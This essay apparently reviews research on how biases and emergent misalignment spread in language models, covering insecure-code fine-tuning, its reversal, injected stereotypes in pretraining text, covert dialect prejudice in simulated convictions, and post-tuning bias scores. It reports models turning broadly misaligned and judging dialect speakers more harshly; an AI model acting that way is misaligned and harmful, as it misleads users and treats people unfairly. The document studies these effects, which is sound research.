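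Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is largely a result of training for too long. In the runs that led to misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before there was any significant effect on other questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least that much by step 8 of 40. If a model can learn most of a task before side effects appear, a bias it learns need not spread.

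In the overlap formula, every step that changes A also changes B. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a similar relationship when researchers fine-tuned whole models. How well a model learned a behaviour in one domain predicted almost perfectly how far that behaviour spread to others (R² = 0.97). Adjusting the training settings generally could not reduce the spread without also reducing the learning.

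The measurement scale may explain part of the disagreement. That study converted its rates to the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so 50% becomes 0, 93% becomes 1.48 and 99% becomes 2.33. A model can therefore still be learning a lot over the last few points of a task, while side effects continue to grow. Schreiber and Goldstein also looked for statistically significant effects, so they could have missed small ones at the start.

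How far a bias spreads also depends on which layers are trained. In the probit study, the slope between learning in the original domain and spread to others was 0.63 when only the bottom three layers were updated, compared with 0.37 for the top three. A developer could limit spread by training only the top layers, but ordinary pretraining updates every layer.

### Reversing the effect

Small amounts of good data can undo emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps on secure code, with four examples per step. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. In Askin and colleagues' grid of topics and tasks, training on good answers for almost any combination similarly removed most of the misalignment.

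The overlap formula predicts this easy reversal, though some see it as a sign that the effect is superficial. If bad code can change answers about health through a shared representation, good health advice should be able to change them back. The result does weaken the idea that a bias becomes permanent once it has spread.

The reversal was also incomplete. The model that Wang and colleagues corrected with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one they corrected with secure code. Training on another subject had mainly suppressed the bias's spread beyond code and left more of the original bias in place.

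Some reports of rapid reversal may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but their result shows that a feature as trivial as answer length can affect both misalignment and its apparent reversal.

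### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The most important objection is still that pretraining text, unlike these fine-tuning data, contains both a prejudice and its opposite. In the simple model, mixed text weakens a bias without removing it. If a quarter of the examples give A a rating of 1 and the rest give it 0, A's rating settles at 0.25. If B's rating started at 0 and B's overlap with A is 0.8, B's rating ends up at 0.2.

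Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples, varying the mix of good and bad data. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong, but with code, 75% of the examples had to be bad. The "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the data were bad, a share too small to produce any misaligned answers. Small amounts of slanted text may therefore change a representation without visibly changing what the model writes.

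A few studies from 2026 vary the text used to train models before fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the text about AI systems. More discussion of misaligned AI made the finished models less aligned, and more positive discussion made them more aligned. Descriptions of AI in pretraining text can therefore affect how a model itself behaves. But the text and the test both concerned AI, so the experiment doesn't show that a bias about one subject spreads to unrelated ones.

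Askin and colleagues measured how a bias spreads between topics in an artificial language. They pretrained a small model on questions that each had two coherent answers. They then trained it to prefer the first answer on every topic, and finally to prefer the second on a single topic. The second answer stands for misalignment, although neither answer is harmful.

The experiment varied how often the second answer appeared in pretraining to test whether early exposure made the later lesson spread further. On the hardest task, spread to other topics rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of second answers rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretraining data can therefore affect how far a later bias spreads, at least when a model has not learned the task well.

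In a related experiment with six tasks, the lesson spread further between topics on tasks the model had learned better. Askin and colleagues suggest that when a model has learned a task well, it may use the same computations for every topic. This is the closest these studies come to directly linking ability and spread, but the result comes from six tasks in one very small model, and the experiment did not vary model size.

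*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an extra stage of training between pretraining and fine-tuning to prevent spread. In this stage, models learned to associate unsafe behaviour with a special marker in the text. They were then less likely to become misaligned after training on risky advice. Giving bad behaviour its own context may reduce its overlap with ordinary questions. However, texts that linked the marker to harmless behaviour also helped somewhat, and the benefit shrank with more than 300 million tokens, so separating contexts is probably only part of the explanation.

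Researchers could test this more directly by adding a bias about one subject, such as bank employees who report fraud, to the pretraining text of models of several sizes. They could then ask the models about nurses, soldiers and civil servants, and compare their answers with those of models trained on a neutral version of the same text.

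## Whether inherited biases are broad because of the model or the data

In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers could trace a bias to its source because they chose the training data. Pretraining text is too large for anyone to know what it contains on every subject, so a broad bias has two possible explanations. Suppose a model treats bank clerks, nurses and soldiers who report wrongdoing as disloyal. It may have learned this from text about bank clerks and applied it to the others, or it may have read text slanted against all three, and its answers would look the same either way.

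The cause of a broad bias affects how developers can correct it. If the model extended the bias from some subjects to others, better text about bank clerks should also improve its answers about nurses. If the training text was slanted on each subject, developers would have to correct each one separately.

### Resnik's case against the model

In *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Philip Resnik starts from the premise that a model trained to match human text will also absorb the prejudices in it. He adds that training on distributions alone gives the model no way to distinguish a prejudice from any other regularity.

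His example is the word "nurse". A nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first statement is part of what the word means. The second happens to be true, and nobody minds if a model uses it. The third also happens to be true, but it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. In the training text, all three appear only as patterns of words occurring together.

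Resnik also describes how a bias can spread to subjects on which the training text isn't biased. *Les Misérables* and the Battle of Thermopylae rarely appear in the same text, but both often appear near the word "outnumbered", so a model can connect them. Such chains can be much longer, and a prejudice about one group could in principle spread through them to another. Resnik does not measure how often this happens, but he cites the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues as an illustration.

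His argument therefore fits both explanations. The prejudice comes from the text, and the training method makes the model absorb it. Only the indirect connections would make the bias broader in the model than in the text.

### From "learned" to "cannot be removed"

Resnik concludes that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now build them. His premises alone don't establish this, because text also contains people's objections to prejudice. In a novel, one character may rebuke another for assuming that the woman at the party is a nurse. A model that predicts the rebuke has learned something about which inferences people object to. Resnik accepts that models can describe the difference between acceptable and objectionable inferences, but he replies that a model's descriptions don't show what it represents internally. This is fair, but it leaves his own claim about internal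 representations untested.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which follows pretraining, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. Developers also penalize the model for moving too far from its original state, so that it keeps what it has learned. Resnik argues that this penalty limits how far they can push the model away from its biases.

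The usual mathematical form of this method shows how strong the limit is. Let P(o) be the original probability of an output o, r(o) the reward for it, and β the strength of the penalty. If training could adjust every probability freely, the best solution would be

P′(o) = P(o) e^(r(o)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that after "The nurse picked up", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.9 and "his" a probability of 0.1. To make them equal, the reward for "his" has to exceed the reward for "her" by β ln 9, or about 2.2β. The penalty makes the correction more expensive but does not rule it out.

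But if the raters reward both words equally, the odds stay at 9 to 1, so a bias they don't notice survives in full, at least in this idealized version. Resnik's other objections are similar in that the ratings come from a fairly small group of people, norms change, and developers can't easily see what the training has done inside the model. These are good reasons to doubt any claim that a bias has gone, but they don't show that removing it is impossible.

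Resnik acknowledges that he has no proof. He says his conclusion could change if developers pretrained models on carefully selected text or on more than text. Some models already train on images, although images can carry stereotypes too.

### The same architecture with different text

If a model's biases come mainly from its training text, changing that text should change them even when the architecture stays the same. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* using BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They trained four sizes of BERT, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, on a large web crawl called CC-100, or on both.

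To measure gender bias, they compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences about 28 occupations. They divided each probability p by the pronoun's probability π when the occupation was hidden:

gap = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

If "nurse" makes "she" three times as likely as usual and "he" half as likely, the gap is the natural log of the ratio between them, ln 6, or about 1.8. These gaps widened slightly with model size in the models trained on Wikipedia but seemed to narrow in those trained on CC-100. On a second measure, negative descriptions of about 50 identity groups generally became more common as models grew, regardless of the training data, and the models trained on CC-100 produced the most.

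Ali and colleagues then found that the CC-100 text was more negative than Wikipedia about most of the groups, while Wikipedia linked "professor" more strongly with male pronouns. This fits the idea that larger models more faithfully reproduce whatever slant their training text has. But the text mentioned the same groups and occupations as the tests, so the experiment can't show whether any bias spread to subjects on which the text was neutral. The models were also small and were trained for only 8,000 steps.

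When the researchers fine-tuned the same models to detect toxic comments, the larger ones wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, but sentences containing words such as "gay" and "homosexual" still had unusually high error rates at every size. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in line with earlier work. So whether bias rises or falls with model size can depend on the task as well as the text.

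### Adding stereotypes to the text

In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) varied the architecture too, training 162 small transformers and 81 n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences. An n-gram model has no shared representations, so it can carry a bias to a new sentence only through shared wording. If transformers picked up a broader bias than n-gram models from the same text, that would be evidence that the bias spread inside the network.

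The researchers trained the models on about 1.5 million sentences from the 2018, 2020 or 2024 version of Wikipedia, plus none, a third or all of a set of 1,000 invented stereotypical sentences. They tested the models on 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigned the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 0.5 is neutral. The last row of the table shows a smaller comparison that used a larger transformer design.

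| Model | No added stereotypes | A third added | All 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 0.423 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
| Transformer, standard attention | 0.420 | 0.482 | 0.475 |
| Transformer, sparse attention | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.514 |
| GPT-2 design, 12 to 14 million parameters | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.491 |

The 1,000 sentences made up 0.07% of the text, yet they raised the standard transformers' score by 5.5 points, or about 83 pairs. The n-gram models' score rose by about a tenth of a point. The transformers may have generalized from some biases to others, or they may have learned each bias separately. The experiment doesn't show which, because the added sentences covered ten categories of bias, the test covered nine similar ones, and the researchers left no category out. In the larger GPT-2 design, the score fell slightly as the researchers added stereotypes.

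The n-gram average is also a poor baseline. The six-word versions appeared strongly anti-stereotypical, scoring about 0.26 with a common way of handling unseen sequences, probably because most six-word sequences in the test had never occurred in training. The model would then have given nearly every word the same tiny probability, so two sentences of equal length would tie, and the scoring rule counts a tie against the stereotype. The two-word versions mostly avoid this problem, and the added sentences also changed their scores by less than one point.

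The choice of Wikipedia version had a larger effect. With no added stereotypes, the standard transformers averaged 0.34 when trained on the 2018 text and 0.47 when trained on the 2020 text. One transformer design scored between 0.44 and 0.46 when trained on three separate samples of the 2020 text, so chance differences between samples probably don't explain the gap. The number of layers and attention heads had no consistent effect. Kabir and colleagues conclude that the training data is the main influence.

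### Geographical bias

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, studied how well models know where places are. They took a model's internal vector for each of 39,504 place names and trained a simple linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from it. As models grew, the predictions improved on every continent, but the errors also became more unequal between countries. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For errors x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, it is

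G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient, G, is a relative measure. Suppose a small model's errors for two countries are 4 and 8, and a larger model's are 1 and 4. The larger model is better on both countries, and the gap between them has shrunk from 4 to 3, but G has risen from 0.17 to 0.30. A higher G therefore does not mean that larger models make bigger errors on the countries where they do worst.

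Uneven coverage in the training text explains some of this inequality. Errors tended to be smaller for countries named more often in a sample of that text, but the correlation was mild, and in the smallest model it was not significant. This bias is a lack of knowledge about certain places, and it can arise without the model generalizing from one country to another. The later audit of entity bias also suggests that the text is a source of bias, since its scores were more than twice as high in English as in Russian or Chinese. A bias held in one representation fully shared across languages should have varied less.

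### Overt and covert prejudice

Racial prejudice is harder to explain by the text alone. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compares what models associate with African Americans when a prompt names the group and when it only quotes someone speaking African American English. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English, as well as unpaired tweets. The models completed sentences such as "A person who says … tends to be", and the researchers compared the probabilities of various adjectives.

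When GPT-4 was asked about African Americans by name, its strongest associations included "passionate" and "intelligent". For speakers of African American English, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the models tested, the models convicted hypothetical defendants in 68.7% of cases when the defendant's statement was in the dialect and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. The statement was the only evidence in these artificial trials, so the results show a potential for harm rather than a measured effect on real people.

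Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. They therefore seem to have at least two partly separate associations, one with the name "African Americans" and one with the dialect. If a single shared representation of the group carried the bias, both kinds of prejudice should have risen or fallen together.

The trend may partly reflect differences between model families, because Hofmann and colleagues grouped models from different families by size. Larger models also predicted text in the dialect better. A model that hardly recognizes a dialect can't react to it much, so covert prejudice may have risen partly because recognition improved.

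The researchers also compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. Favourability runs from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of overt stereotypes | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Favourability of overt stereotypes | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Strength of covert stereotypes | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability of covert stereotypes | −1.146 | −1.029 |

Only the changes in overt stereotypes were statistically significant. The reward formula predicts this if raters penalize insults to a named group but don't notice a harsher judgement of someone's dialect. Hofmann and colleagues give a similar explanation based on the data. Web text contains both kinds of racism, but developers filter out and train against only the kind they recognize. This can explain why overt prejudice is low, but not why it would fall with size among models trained on the same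 filtered text.

Developers' choices might matter in two further ways. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that African American dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections, partly because quality filters remove it. The models that developers use to score answers during post-training also tend to give it lower scores.

### Retests on newer models

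In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They still showed covert prejudice, and it was stronger when a model saw both versions of a tweet side by side.

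Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found that bias increased when the prompt identified the dialect. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues' overt test named a racial group without quoting a speaker, while this one named the dialect and also showed the tweet. But *Aligning to What?* (2025) used a test closer to the original, and every model it tested associated mainly unfavourable traits with African Americans when the prompt named them. The positive overt stereotypes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may therefore reflect how OpenAI trained those models more than any general effect of scale.

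The increase seen in side-by-side comparisons also depends on how we measure it. One of Kondapally and colleagues' main measures divides the average difference between the two ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. As in the entity audit, more consistent differences can raise the score even if the average difference stays the same, and seeing both tweets at once could make a model more consistent.

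### Preferences that become more coherent

A broad bias could also be part of a general system of preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, where it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

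The researchers take this as evidence that value systems emerge with scale and go beyond repeating biases in the training data. But their own statistical model suggests a simpler reading. It gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take three outcomes with average values of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the square root in the formula is 1, about 16% of triples will be cyclic. If it is 0.25, fewer than 0.1% will be. The ranking is the same in both cases and only the noise has changed. A small model could therefore have the same preferences as a large one but express them less reliably, just as larger models in the entity audit may have ranked countries more consistently without reacting to their names more strongly.

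Coherence also doesn't show where a ranking came from. People agree about many outcomes, and a model that learned those shared preferences from text would have few cycles in its preferences. A better test of breadth is the experiment in which Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias in new scenarios as well, although it was again fine-tuning on text that all pushed in one direction.

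### What post-training changes

The preference test allowed only "A" or "B", and models often behave differently when they can decline to choose. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models, including many pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. One of its tests describes two people and asks a question that the description doesn't settle, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is the number of stereotypical answers minus the number of anti-stereotypical ones, as a percentage of all questions.

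| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 11.95 | 15.71 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion | 18.59 | 1.38 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 70 billion | 0.42 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | −3.89 | 5.83 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 4.36 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | −1.25 | 0.07 |

After tuning, the medium and large models scored close to zero, while the two smallest became more stereotypical. These scores are averages over nine kinds of bias, so biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

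Much of the improvement came from models answering "unknown" instead of choosing a person. Tuning changed more than half of the biased answers of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B to "unknown". On a second test, which offered only the two people as answers, stereotypical preferences reappeared, especially in the smaller models. "Unknown" is the right answer to an unanswerable question, so the change is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the preference has gone.

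Declining to answer can even raise the score. Suppose a model gives 60 stereotypical and 40 anti-stereotypical answers to 100 questions, for a score of 60 − 40 = 20. If tuning changes 10 of the stereotypical answers and 25 of the anti-stereotypical ones to "unknown", the score rises to 50 − 15 = 35. Jeong and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in the smallest LLaMA model.

They also argue that tuning leaves the model's representations largely intact, because the similarity between the same layer's activations before and after tuning averaged at least 0.94. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry, but large patterns in the activations dominate it. For example, if a network has only two independent directions and the second has a tenth of the variance of the first, erasing the second still leaves a similarity of 1/√(1 + 0.1²),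 or about 0.995. A bias could lie along such a minor direction, so the forced choices are better evidence that the old preferences survive.

### Cutting a bias out of the network

Researchers can also try to find a bias inside a network and remove it. The simplest method assumes that the bias lies along one direction v, of length 1, and subtracts that component from every activation vector x:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

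Godey and colleagues cite Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), who applied a step of this kind repeatedly. They trained a classifier to detect an attribute such as gender, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left.

The damage from this subtraction depends on how much useful features overlap with v. A feature that is also of length 1 shrinks to 0.8 if its overlap with v is 0.6, and to about 0.44 if the overlap is 0.9. A model without any information about gender might stop treating nurses as women by default, but it would also be worse at identifying who "she" refers to in a story about a nurse and her brother.

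There is little evidence that such removal works. Kabir and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Gonen and Goldberg, which found that methods for removing gender bias from word vectors mostly hid it. In fine-tuned models, subtracting the "toxic persona" feature improved behaviour, but removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse. None of these results shows that developers can remove a bias learned in pretraining from a large model without changing anything else.

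Retraining has had partial success. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard English version. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared them side by side.

Successfully removing a bias would show that it is not stored all over the network, but would not be evidence against the claim that bias spreads. If removing one direction reduced the biases about clerks, nurses and soldiers together, all three must have depended on the same representation, as that claim requires. But the model could have formed that representation from text that was slanted against all three groups, so examining the finished network can't settle whether the breadth came from the model or the data.

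### An experiment with held-out subjects

Researchers could separate the two explanations by extending the pretraining test already suggested for bank employees who report fraud. They would need a third version of the text, in addition to the neutral one and the one slanted only against people who report one particular bank. The third would have as many slanted passages as the second, but they would be divided among people who report that bank, a hospital and an army.

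Researchers would train models of several sizes on each version and ask about people who report the hospital. Let b be the increase in bias about the bank's employees, compared with the neutral version, and h the same increase for the hospital's employees. In models trained on the second version, the ratio h / b measures how much of the bias spreads to the hospital. If b is 0.40 and h is 0.10, a quarter of it has spread. Researchers would divide by b because larger models may learn the original bias better. If the bias is broad only because of the text, h should be near zero in the second version and clearly positive in the third.

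The researchers would need to train n-gram models on the same text to measure how much of the effect shared wording can produce. They would also need to test the language models before and after post-training, and with and without the option to decline to answer.

The same models could show whether the bias follows the relation or the entity. The hospital stories keep the relation, "reported an employer", but change the entity, while stories about the bank's loans or its football sponsorship do the reverse. If larger models rely more on abstract relations, they should show more of the bias in the hospital stories than smaller ones do, and less of it in stories about the bank's other affairs.
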